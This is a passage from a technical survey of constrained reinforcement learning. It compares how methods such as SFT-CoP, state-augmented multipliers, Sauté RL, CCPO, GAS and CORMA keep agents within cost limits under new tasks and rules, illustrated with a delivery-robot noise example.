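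SFT-CoP uses the mix only to find the multiplier, then takes the highest-scoring action. With an estimate near 4/7, the robot may therefore drive A every day, like the robot that always took the short route past the hospital. The paper leaves open how to get a randomised policy with a similar guarantee.

One way to get randomised behaviour is to store randomised policies. Forward-backward representations learn a family of policies before any task has a reward, but the standard version may produce only deterministic ones. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for randomness, so their family ranges from uniformly random to nearly deterministic behaviour. At test time, they search the family for the policy that does best on a new objective. The objective can be any differentiable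 function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, so it could include a steep, smooth penalty for noise above a cap. They prove that with exact training the family contains a nearly optimal policy for every such objective, although the search may not find it.

The right multiplier also varies from place to place, so SFT-CoP re-estimates it as the robot moves, either at every step or at intervals. The algorithm applies the same limit each time and doesn't deduct earlier noise. A robot that has made four units of noise by midday may therefore plan to make four more.

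### What the bound covers

The paper's first proposition limits how far the robot's combined score can fall short of the best. Write $Q_\lambda=Q_r-\lambda(Q_c-d)$ for that score, $\lambda^*$ for the correct multiplier and $\tilde\lambda$ for the estimate. Each stored policy $i$ is optimal for its own old task, which has reward weights $w_{r,i}$, cost weights $w_{c,i}$ and multiplier $\lambda_i^*$. Then $Q^{*}_{\lambda^*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_{\tilde\lambda}(s,a)$ is at most

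$$\min_i\Bigl[\tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\lVert w_r-w_{r,i}\rVert+\phi_{\max}\lVert\lambda^*w_c-\lambda_i^*w_{c,i}\rVert+|\lambda^*-\tilde\lambda|+\epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)\Bigr)+2d\,|\lambda^*-\lambda_i^*|\Bigr].$$

- $\lVert w_r-w_{r,i}\rVert$ measures how much the task has changed, as in the theorem for ordinary GPI.
- $\lVert\lambda^*w_c-\lambda_i^*w_{c,i}\rVert$ measures how much the penalty has changed. It can be large even if the cost function is the same, because it includes the multipliers.
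- $|\lambda^*-\tilde\lambda|$ is the error in the estimated multiplier.
- $\epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)$ comes from errors of up to $\epsilon$ in the stored totals. The penalty magnifies errors in the cost.
- $2d\,|\lambda^*-\lambda_i^*|$ arises because the combined score credits the robot with $\lambda d$ for the noise it is allowed to make, and that credit changes with the multiplier.

The proposition assumes that all tasks share one limit, but the same proof works for different limits if the last term becomes $2\,|\lambda^*d-\lambda_i^*d_i|$. When the limit drops from 4 to 0.5, the multiplier rises by about 3.4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and feature lists of norm at most 1, the penalty term alone then allows a loss of about 69, although no policy could deliver more than 10 parcels. The bound is therefore of little use for a library trained under a much looser limit.

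It also does not limit violations. At the correct multiplier of 4/7 under the cap of 4, policy A has a combined score of $10-\tfrac{4}{7}(8-4)$, or about 7.7. That equals the score of the best lawful mix, so a robot that always follows A has no shortfall on the left-hand side, yet it makes 8 units of noise, twice the cap.

Overestimating the multiplier doesn't fix this. If $\tilde\lambda$ is greater than $\lambda^*$, it follows that the robot exceeds the limit by at most the bound divided by $\tilde\lambda-\lambda^*$. But the bound includes the term $2(\tilde\lambda-\lambda^*)/(1-\gamma)$, so this quotient is never below $2/(1-\gamma)$. The paper assumes that the cost of each step is at most 1, which makes $2/(1-\gamma)$ twice the largest total cost any policy could have.

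### Three simulated tests

The evidence that SFT-CoP keeps agents safe therefore comes from experiments. The first experiment adds traps to a four-room grid like the one Barreto and colleagues used. The agent works through 128 tasks, each with new random rewards for the objects, and each step in a trap incurs a cost of 0.1.

The second test uses the simulated arm from the same earlier work, again with four training targets and eight others. Six of the 12 targets now lie at the centre of an unsafe region, so the arm can't reach them without incurring a cost. The third test is a simulated robot that must reach a goal past two traps. The robot can earn extra reward by touching either of two buttons, one of which is inside a trap. The button rewards change across four tasks.

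The experiments compared SFT-CoP with two methods that learn each task under the constraint without transfer, with ordinary successor features that add the cost to the reward, and with a risk-aware version of successor features. The two methods without transfer didn't converge in the time allowed. SFT-CoP generally entered unsafe states the fewest times.

Some failures were unavoidable because the agents took random actions to explore. When the researchers turned off exploration after task 64 in the four rooms, SFT-CoP almost stopped failing. A version that estimated the multiplier but didn't choose among several stored policies failed about as often as the full method and collected less reward. This suggests that most of the safety comes from the multiplier and most of the reward from the library.

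Another experiment in the four rooms compared an estimated multiplier with fixed values of 0, which ignores the cost, and 1, which subtracts the unscaled cost from the reward. The agent failed less often with the estimated multiplier than with either fixed value. Estimating it less frequently led to more failures, but still clearly fewer than with the fixed values.

This is a weak test of estimation because neither fixed value is a serious penalty. At a multiplier of 1, the penalty for a step in a trap is 0.1 and an object can be worth up to 1, so the agent often does better by walking through a trap. The limit in this environment was 0.000005, far below the cost of a single trap step, so the rule was close to a ban. A large fixed penalty might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't try one. Estimation should matter more for a moderate cap, where too heavy a penalty wastes reward.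 In separate runs with different limits, the agent failed less often when the limit was tighter, and its estimated costs followed the limits.

The paper's mathematics allows each task to have its own cost function, but the experiments don't vary it. According to the appendix, the traps and unsafe regions stay in the same places, and only the object rewards, targets or button rewards change. Every stored policy was therefore trained under the same rule that later applied to it. This is like a city changing the delivery task but keeping the same noise order.

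The experiments do not test a library trained under one limit and used under another, a library trained without the rule, or a rule about something new. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that most transfer work with successor features likewise varies the reward function but not the other conditions of the task. The agents in these experiments also kept learning during each task, so only the eight extra targets for the arm show how the stored policies perform on tasks they never trained for.

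### Penalising variance instead of cost

The risk-aware method in that comparison comes from Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*. It has no separate cost or limit. It scores a policy by its expected reward minus a penalty for how much the total reward varies from one attempt to the next. Besides the successor features $\psi$, the agent stores a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the feature totals vary together, and it scores each action as

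$$\psi^{\top}w+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w,$$

with a negative $\beta$ for an agent that avoids risk. New weights still require no new training.

An agent that reuses cautious policies also needs to account for risk when it compares them. Gimelfarb and colleagues show this on a small grid with two kinds of trap. In one old task both kinds carry a penalty of 20, in the other neither is penalized, and in the new task only the first kind is. The best cautious route for the new task combines parts of the two stored routes. GPI found this route when the scores included risk but missed it when they included only average returns, even though both stored policies were optimal for a cautious agent on their own tasks. The new task resembles the repeal of half a rule, so this example is closer to a change of rules than the SFT-CoP experiments are.

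In a larger test in the four rooms, traps went off at random. The risk-aware agent's failure rate fell over 128 tasks, while that of the agent with ordinary successor features rose slightly. The risk-aware agent earned less total reward, however, because it avoided objects near the traps. With the simulated arm, it also failed much less often on eight targets it had never trained on.

However, variance is a poor substitute for many rules. A robot that makes exactly five units of noise every morning has no variance in its noise, so it receives no risk penalty. A robot that usually makes none and occasionally makes two is penalized, although it is far quieter. No value of $\beta$ corresponds to a cap of four units.

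*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* reports the same weakness in the opposite direction. The risk-aware agent avoided added objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time, because an uncertain gain raises the variance just as an uncertain loss does. SFT-CoP didn't have this problem. The two methods were about equally safe when the danger was rare, with traps that went off on 5% of steps or unsafe regions on 3.5%.

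### Keeping a rule-abiding policy in the library

Suppose the council sets the cap at 0.5 and the library contains only A and B. Every mix of the two makes at least one unit of noise, so none is lawful. SFT-CoP excludes this case by assuming that some mix of stored policies meets the limit. Without such a mix, the algorithm keeps choosing B, which is half a unit over the cap, and raises the multiplier indefinitely. An engineer could take the rising multiplier as a warning, but the robot would keep following B.

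The remedy is to train a policy like C in advance, even though nobody would choose it for its deliveries. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) base their method on such a policy in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. Before deployment, they simulate a range of tasks and store a nearly optimal policy for each representative one, plus one cautious policy that meets the constraints of all of them with some margin.

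In the real task, the agent starts with only the cautious policy, then mixes in the most promising other policy, at first very rarely. Suppose C is known to be silent and no policy makes more than 20 units of noise per round, but the robot's estimate for B may be wrong. The robot can still use B on 2.5% of rounds, because even in the worst case the noise would average 0.5 units per round. As trials confirm that B makes about one unit, the robot can raise B's share towards one half. If the observed rewards or costs differ too much from what the simulations predicted, it drops that policy and tries another.

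Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mix the agent uses along the way meets the limit on average. They also show that the number of trials grows at least with the inverse square of the cautious policy's margin, so halving the margin at least quadruples the trials. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. The agent doesn't adjust any learned weights, so this counts as reuse without retraining, though the robot does need real trials.

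Their experiment used a seven-by-seven grid with unsafe cells and ten test tasks. Their method and three rivals all stayed within the safety limit, and theirs lost roughly half as much reward during testing as the best rival. But the unsafe cells and the limit were the same in every task. Only how often the agent's moves went astray varied, and the policy for the task where this happened most was safe in all the others. The theory does allow the cost function to vary, provided that one policy satisfies every version. Such a policy may still break a different kind of rule. For example, a robot that keeps quiet everywhere will satisfy any noise order its engineers might have simulated, but it may violate a ban on filming.

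### When the cost function is new

Girstl and colleagues tested a cost function that was new to the agent. Their method, SafeDSR, uses the successor features of one policy instead of a library. The agent crosses a two-room grid to reach a goal. Each step in a cost cell adds 1 to its total cost, which is limited to 5 per trip. The cost cells formed a diamond during training. The researchers then rearranged them into either a large square, which left much less room to pass, or an inverted diamond, which turned almost all the safe cells into cost cells and vice versa.

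The agent adapted in stages. It first refitted only its reward and cost weights, then adjusted the multiplier, and finally retrained the whole network. On the square, refitting the weights was enough for the agent to move its route quickly towards the new safe area. The agent also found a route through the inverted diamond, even though its old policy had avoided the ground it now had to cross.

Later stages helped less consistently. The agent knew little about the areas its old rule had forbidden. The researchers gave some agents random observations from the whole grid beforehand, including the forbidden areas, but no information about how moves lead from one place to another. These agents tended to improve with full retraining on the inverted diamond, while the others sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that the other agents had no useful features for the areas they used to avoid.

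The evidence for adaptation is mainly plotted paths, because the researchers think success rates can't be compared across layouts. The paths show that the agent can find a route that obeys the new rule, but not how reliably it follows one. Reliability was modest even in the main experiments, where the rule never changed. SafeDSR reached the goal within the limit on a little over 60% of trips in the two-room grid and a little over 30% in the three-room grid.

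## A requirement that no fixed weighting can express

Successor features and SFT-CoP both turn a rule into a weight on some measured quantity. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) opens with a simple task for which no choice of weights works.

A patrol robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to region 1 or region 2. From a region it can only stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

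The two requirements take up two thirds of the robot's time, so it can spend at most one third at the base. It reaches that maximum by flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between its two possible moves, so that in the long run it spends a third of its time in each place.

### Why no weights single out this policy

Suppose each step at the base earns 1, and each step in a region earns that region's multiplier.

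| Multipliers of the two regions | Best policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Shuttle between the base and a region | At least one region gets a quarter of the time or less |
| Larger one at least 1, other one smaller | Avoid the region with the smaller multiplier | That region gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in one region forever | The other region gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy | Every policy ties |

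When both multipliers are 1, the robot earns 1 per step whatever it does, so all policies tie for best, including the coin-flipping policy and one that never visits region 2. The multipliers are still correct, because subtracting the required third for each region gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, the largest share of time the robot can spend at the base. The delivery example with a short route and a detour had a similar tie, but only between two routes.

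The multipliers don't reflect how strict the requirement is. The correct multipliers would still be 1 and 1 if the robot had to spend 40% of its time in each region, or any other equal share between a quarter and a half. At 40%, the fair coin would break the rule, because the robot would have to stay in a region three times out of four instead of half the time.

Adding more measurements to the reward doesn't help. For any reward that depends only on the current state and action, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in a given state. That policy always makes the same move from the base, so in the long run it neglects one of the regions. It therefore breaks the requirement but scores at least as well as every policy that meets it.

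A robot with a memory doesn't need the coin, because it can repeat the sequence base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2 and still spend a third of its time in each place. The right move from the base then depends on where the robot went last, which it can't tell from its present location.

### A library with exact estimates can still fail

Suppose the robot has a library of four policies, each best for some choice of multipliers, and knows their successor features exactly. With fixed weights, generalised policy improvement (GPI) will always leave the base for the same region unless the scores tie. They tie at the correct multipliers, where even the smallest error in an estimate can decide where the robot goes. More accurate estimates wouldn't fix this, because the correct scores don't favour the coin.

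The robot could instead pick one of the four policies at random each morning and follow it all day:

| Stored policy | Base | Region 1 | Region 2 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between base and region 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shuttle between base and region 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Stay in region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Stay in region 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Average over many days | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

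On average this matches the coin-flipping policy, but every day the robot neglects at least one region. A random choice between whole policies can satisfy a requirement on average over many runs without satisfying it in any of them.

Standard guarantees for constrained training have the same weakness. As Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, methods that adjust the policy and the multiplier together usually come with a guarantee only for a policy picked at random from all those produced during training. Any one of those policies may break a limit badly. Engineers normally deploy the last policy, but the policies can keep oscillating as training continues.

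Flipping the coin at every step is better, since the shares in any long enough run will be close to a third. But randomness can itself be undesirable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard for most popular kinds of constraint, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. The paper gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal policies of this kind.

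### A budget for every run

Some rules need more than a good long-run average. If the council caps noise at four units per day, a quiet Tuesday doesn't make up for exceeding the cap on Monday. SFT-CoP doesn't track how much of the day's budget remains. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does, by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at the limit, each cost reduces it, and the agent receives a large penalty at every step while the budget is below zero. The agent can therefore learn to be more careful when it has used most of its budget.

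With an infinite penalty, any policy whose expected total is finite must stay within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Sootla and colleagues compared this method with agents that had to meet the limit only on average. In a double-pendulum balancing test, those agents learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between runs, even though the pendulum's motion was not random. On a simpler pendulum task, the agents with a budget stayed within it in every test run, but they exceeded it in a few runs of a more complicated navigation task.

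### Letting the multiplier move during operation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also give the agent a memory, in their case the multipliers. Before deployment, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that takes the state and the multipliers as inputs. Training samples many combinations of states and multipliers so that the agent learns to maximise the weighted reward for every setting of the multipliers.

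During operation, the multipliers start at zero. The agent follows the policy for $T_0$ steps and then updates the multiplier of each requirement:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\;\lambda_i-\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_t\bigl(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ is the quantity that requirement $i$ constrains, $c_i$ is the level $r_i$ must reach on average, and $\eta$ is the step size. For the patrol robot, $r_i$ is 1 in region $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $c_i$ is one third. The policy's learned weights don't change.

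At first both multipliers are below 1, and the robot shuttles between the base and whichever region has the larger multiplier. The robot spends only about a quarter of its time in each region, so both multipliers gradually rise. When one passes 1, the robot stays in that region. With a step size of 0.5, each full round it spends there lowers that region's multiplier by 1/3 and raises the other's by 1/6, so the robot eventually leaves.

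The multiplier is proportional to how far the robot has fallen behind on that region, as long as the multiplier never hits zero. With the step size of 0.5 and rounds of 10 steps that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used, a multiplier of 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 20 steps. In their simulation, the robot's probability of staying in region 1 kept switching between 0 and 1. No single round met the requirement, but the average over all rounds was one third.

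### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, the long-run average of every required quantity reaches its level with probability one, so the guarantee covers each run and not only the average over runs. The expected long-run reward also comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far the measured quantities can be from their required levels.

The policy must be a true maximiser for every multiplier it is given. Some policy must exceed all the requirements by a margin, and the rewards must be bounded. The average over each round must be an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. An appendix replaces this last condition with sufficiently long rounds and a more technical assumption.

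For the patrol robot, $B^2$ is 5/9 if $B$ covers both regions together, as the proof requires. A step size of 0.5 then allows a loss of about 0.14, so the theorem guarantees the robot only about 19% of its time at the base instead of 33%. Cutting the step size to 0.05 reduces the possible loss to about 0.014, but the robot then has to fall 200 steps behind before the multiplier reaches 1.

The guarantee for each run holds only in the limit, as the run continues forever. It is weaker than a budget because it doesn't cap the shortfall on any particular day. The updates also have to continue, because the policy in use when they stop may be to stay in region 1 forever.

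In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. After a million training iterations, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. This was a fairly easy test of the trade-off, since the agent had no other reward to maximise and half its time was free. But the method updated the multipliers after every step, and one step is a poor estimate of a long-run average, so it worked under conditions that the main theorem doesn't cover.

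Learning the policies beforehand also makes the agent respond faster. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the patrol task with a standard method that keeps training its policy while the multipliers change. After region 1's multiplier passed 1, that method needed about 8,000 more rounds to relearn its policy and switch, and the shortfall kept growing during those rounds.

The required levels $c_i$ don't affect which policy is best for given multipliers, so an engineer can change these levels in the update without retraining. A new kind of rule needs a new multiplier, and the policy must first learn how to respond to it. For the patrol task, the four stored policies would be enough, because one of them is best whatever the multipliers. They fail under fixed weights because the robot has no signal for when to switch between them. Harder tasks may need many more policies.

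*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to dividing tasks among several agents. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), the agents communicate to agree on multipliers. Constraint violations shrink with more rounds of communication, a better-connected network, smaller steps or a more flexible policy.

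### Using a bonus for randomness

A small bonus for choosing at random, which breaks ties between policies, also solves the patrol problem. When both multipliers are 1, the bonus makes flipping a fair coin the only best policy. If the requirement rises to 40%, the multipliers settle slightly above 1, and the robot stays in each region three times out of four.

Lu and colleagues prove that training with such a bonus can produce a single randomized policy that nearly meets several limits and earns close to the best reward. This avoids choosing at random between whole policies, but the policy is trained for particular limits, so a new limit requires more training.

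Forward-backward representations, which learn their family of policies in advance, have two parts. The backward part $B$ compresses any reward $R$ into a short list of numbers, the code $z = BR$. The forward part $F_z$ describes where the policy with code $z$ leads. Their product, $F_z^{\top}B$, estimates how often that policy will take each action in each state. The value of an action is $F_z^{\top}z$, and each policy takes the action with the highest value under its own code. If these estimates are exact, the policy with code $BR$ is the best one for reward $R$, so the agent needs no further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses this method to control humanoid robots.

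In practice the representation is rarely exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. With fewer numbers, the estimated values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. It is also unclear whether the usual training converges. The paper's simpler version, which learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, performed 24% better on average without further training.

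### Searching a family of random policies

An example from Bagatella and colleagues shows why a lack of random policies matters, even when the representation is exact. It has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally often. Each policy takes the action with the larger number in its code. This rule satisfies all the forward-backward equations and gives the best policy for every reward, but every policy uses only one action, the worst possible result for this goal.

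In the soft version, which includes the bonus for randomness, the length of the code controls how random the policy is. With a code of zero, the patrol robot chooses as if by flipping a fair coin.

Their guarantee that this family contains a nearly optimal policy has a short proof. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, we can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. That policy maximizes this reward plus the bonus for randomness, so the family contains it. If the optimal policy never takes some actions, mixing in a little uniform randomness gives a policy in the family that does almost as well. The proof assumes exact training, so the limits on code length matter here too.

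To find a policy for a new objective, the researchers draw 1,024 codes at random, estimate where each code's policy would spend its time, and keep the policy with the best predicted score. They make these estimates either from the forward and backward parts or with a separate generative model, which they also train beforehand.

In the first test of the method on constraints, the agent chose a point on a plane and then stayed there. It had to spend as much time as possible near a goal, but less than 90% of the time. With the separate model, the soft version scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, while the standard version scored 0. The result is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval was ±0.52 over three training runs. Without the separate model, the soft version also scored 0. Its predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40, versus 0.96 with the model,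 so the search could easily choose a bad policy.

The test also measured only whether the agent satisfied the limit on average. Because the agent never moves after its first choice, it spends either all or none of a run near the goal. It can therefore reach the goal and satisfy the average limit only by going there in fewer than 90% of runs, and every run in which it does so exceeds the limit.

The second test used four simulated bodies that had to move quickly in one direction. The constraint only required them to move backwards at least a little of the time. The soft and standard versions had overlapping confidence intervals on all four bodies. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that policies without randomness may be good enough for some of these tasks. The soft version did much better than the standard version at imitating a random expert's states and actions, a task where randomness clearly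 matters.

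## Policies trained in advance for a range of limits

A policy can take the limit as an input. The robot's policy network receives the state of the street and the council's current noise limit, and the robot drives more quietly when the limit is lower. When the council changes the limit, an engineer enters the new number. Because the robot learned during training how to behave under different limits, it doesn't compare stored policies or search for a multiplier.

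How far engineers can trust such a policy depends on how the new limit relates to the trained ones. Suppose they trained the robot under noise caps of 2, 4 and 6 units per round. Under a cap of 5, the policy must interpolate between trained limits, and under a cap of 1 it must extrapolate beyond them. If the robot also has a speeding cap, it may face a new combination of familiar limits, such as a noise cap of 2 with a speeding cap of 10 when it trained under each but never both at once. A ban on filming adds a new cost function, and the policy has no input for it.

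### Learning from a few limits

The simplest approach is to add the limit to the state and train as usual. But the agent gathers experience under only a few limits, so it learns little about the others. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced CCPO, which extends the policy to those other limits in two steps.

CCPO first learns to estimate future reward and future cost under any limit $d$. It writes each estimate as a product:

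$$Q(s,a\,|\,d)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(d)$$

This resembles successor features, but the weights $z(d)$ represent a limit $d$ instead of a task. If the weights change smoothly with $d$, a network that has learned them at limits of 40 and 60 can estimate them at 50.

CCPO then uses the estimates to improve the policy $\pi$ at many limits, including ones under which the agent never gathered data. For each limit it computes improved action probabilities $q$:

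$$q(a\,|\,s,d)\;\propto\;\pi(a\,|\,s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\,|\,d)-\lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a\,|\,d)}{\eta_d}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_d$ is the multiplier for that limit, and $\eta_d$ controls how far $q$ may move from the current policy. Both come from solving a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can do reliably. For the short route (reward 10, six loud seconds) and the silent detour (reward 7), a multiplier of 0.5 leaves the odds between them unchanged. With a multiplier of 1 and $\eta_d=1$, the odds shift towards the detour by a factor of about 20. The policy network learns to imitate $q$ at all the sampled limits, so the agent doesn't need the multipliers after training.

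The researchers prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed any limit inside a chosen interval. The bound shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training limits grows. They assume that the values factor as above and that $z(d)$ is a polynomial plus random noise. The bound doesn't cover limits outside the interval.

In the experiments, simulated balls, cars, drones and ants had to run fast or move in circles without leaving a safe area. The agents gathered data under limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the researchers tested them at every fifth value from 10 to 70. Six of the ten new limits fell between the training limits, and four fell outside their range. CCPO exceeded the new limits by an average of 0.3 to 3.3 units, depending on the task. Two standard methods with the limit added to the state exceeded them by an average of 3.5 to 22.9 units.

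These averages don't separate interpolation from extrapolation. Limits of 65 and 70 are easy to obey, since an agent that behaves as if the limit were 60 breaks neither. Limits of 10 and 15 are harder. An agent that handled every other limit perfectly but reached 20 under those two would exceed the limit by 1.5 units on average. CCPO's average was below 1 in three of the five tasks, so it probably adjusted to limits below 20 in those tasks, but the averages are weak evidence of extrapolation.

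The researchers also trained separate policies for single limits and blended the outputs of the two nearest ones. On the new limits in one drone task, the better-performing version of this blend exceeded the limit by 60 units on average, but with the ant it almost never exceeded the limit and was safer than CCPO. Blending can fail partly because a command halfway between two safe steering commands can be unsafe. Choosing one of the two policies at random for each run, as in SFT-CoP's mix, would at least keep the average cost within the limit if each policy met its own limit.

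### Imitating recorded runs

The constrained decision transformer, also from 2023, learns only from recorded runs. Each recorded step is labeled with the total reward and total cost accumulated over the rest of the run. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict the recorded action from these totals and the last few steps. An engineer then enters the totals the robot should achieve, and the network produces the kind of actions that led to such totals in the recordings.

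After each step, the program reduces the reward and cost inputs by the amounts the robot has just received, so the cost input is always the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.

*GAS* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of this design. The engineer has to request a total reward as well as a limit, without knowing which pairs are possible. If the recordings contain only rounds like those of policies A, B and C, no round delivers 10 parcels with one unit of noise. If the engineer requests that pair, nothing in the design makes the network deliver fewer parcels rather than break the limit. The network also imitates whole runs, so it has trouble combining a quiet morning from one recording with a productive afternoon from another.

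The GAS method trains two more networks on the recordings. One estimates the highest reward the agent can still collect within the limit, and the other estimates the cost that goes with it. The policy receives both estimates, which makes it less sensitive to an unrealistic request. GAS also cuts the recordings into shorter segments so that it can learn from the good part of a mediocre run.

GAS gives recordings that did better than its current estimate more weight than those that did worse, nine times as much at a setting of 0.9. It doesn't simply take the highest recorded reward, because that would favour lucky runs. At a setting of 0.99, the agent broke limits in a drone task, which the researchers attribute to lucky runs.

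They compared GAS with the constrained decision transformer and with CAPS, which stores policies with different trade-offs and chooses among them according to the limit. Tight limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest cost for the task, and loose limits were 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows averages over eight tasks, with reward as a share of the best recorded run's reward and cost as a share of the limit.

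| Method | Reward, tight limits | Cost, tight limits | Reward, loose limits | Cost, loose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The transformer exceeded the limit when it was tight and left more of it unused when it was loose. GAS corrected the overruns with almost no loss of reward, though it lost more reward in two further tasks with a simulated car. In those tasks, the transformer incurred more than twice the permitted cost under tight limits. GAS stayed within the limits on average, but its rewards were 0.56 and 0.50, compared with the transformer's 0.71 and 0.72.

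All these limits lay within the range that GAS covered in training, so the experiments tested interpolation only.

### Several limits at once

In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) study robots with up to three limits: one on collisions or leaving the permitted area, one on driving too fast and one on driving too slowly. The obvious way to extend the constrained decision transformer to several limits is to give it one cost input for each. This version broke at least one limit in each of nine tasks with unseen combinations of three limits, and the cost that was highest relative to its limit averaged 1.85 times that limit.

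Ni and colleagues give two reasons why a transformer may have trouble meeting several limits at once. Each limit allows a different reward, and the transformer has no explicit mechanism for reconciling them. The engineer's reward target may also be too high for all the limits together, in which case the network selects actions that increase reward but reduce safety. A more practical problem is that each extra limit lengthens the input, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of that length.

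Their method, CORMA, trains a small "expert" network for each limit. The expert predicts how much reward the agent can still collect given what remains of that one budget. Another network, the router, gives each expert a weight $\alpha_i$ that depends on the situation. If expert $i$ predicts a reward $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the agent draws its reward target at random from a distribution centred on

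$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the noise expert predicts 8 parcels with a variance of 4, the speeding expert predicts 4 parcels with a variance of 1, and the weights are equal. The target is then centred on 4.8 parcels, closer to the more certain prediction. An action network receives the target and all the remaining budgets. It uses Mamba, a sequence network whose computation grows linearly with input length.

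The next table gives the results for the nine tasks with unseen combinations. Reward ranges from 0 for the worst recorded run to 100 for the best. The worst cost ratio is the highest ratio of cost to limit among the three constraints.

| Method | Reward | Worst cost ratio | Tasks within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with several cost inputs | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
| Mamba with several cost inputs | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 |
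| Transformer with experts and router | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |

The new combinations differed from familiar ones by at most 5%, measured as a root mean square over the three limits. Such a small change can't explain costs 85% above a limit. Even on familiar combinations of three limits, the transformer met the limits in only one of 15 cases, so its main problem was handling three limits at all. CORMA met 26 of 30 familiar combinations of two or three limits, and its worst violation was 9%.

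In separate drone tests, CORMA kept all three costs within their limits when the combination of limits differed by up to 15% from those used in training. These combinations lay just outside the trained region, so the tests also involved a little extrapolation. None of the tests involved a new cost function.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that CORMA can combine what it has learned. The researchers deleted every recorded run that met all the target limits at once, so the agent had no complete example to imitate. CORMA still met the limits in all 12 tasks, with an average worst cost ratio of 0.97. The transformer earned the same average reward, 80.2, but its ratio was 1.52.

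CORMA does not guarantee safety under new combinations of limits. Under all its limits, the robot can earn no more reward than under the strictest one alone, but CORMA's target is a weighted average of the predictions for each limit, which is higher than the lowest prediction unless they all agree. In the parcel example, the target is 4.8 even though the speeding limit allows only about 4. The method therefore relies on the router to favour the strictest limit and on the action network to respect the remaining budgets. Ni and colleagues bound the gap to the best policy that obeys the limits, but the bound takes the size of the network's errors as given and grows with the square of the run's length.

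### Learning where the costs are

In those experiments, the agent had already learned during training what incurred a cost. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lets the location of the costs change too. The policy receives the remaining budget and a record of its earlier attempts at the current task, including their rewards and costs. Its weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can improve as the record grows.

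One test used a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal and 25 invisible obstacles. The agent could find the obstacles only by stepping onto them, and each such step counted as 1 towards a limit. The obstacles and goals tended to be near the centre in training and near the edge in the tests. Over successive attempts, the agent earned more reward and stepped onto obstacles less often. It earned more reward when the limit was higher, and it stayed within the limit on nearly every attempt. The same pattern appeared in simulations with continuous movement.

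The tested budgets lay inside the trained range. The new layouts were new cost functions, since different squares carried a cost, but the kind of cost was familiar. The old and new layouts also overlapped. Moeini and colleagues prove that they separate completely as a setting that concentrates the obstacles goes to infinity, but the experiments used a moderate value of 0.5, so training could include obstacles near the edge. A delivery robot trained this way might learn the boundaries of a new quiet zone from a few penalties, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to learn a new kind of rule, such as a ban on filming.

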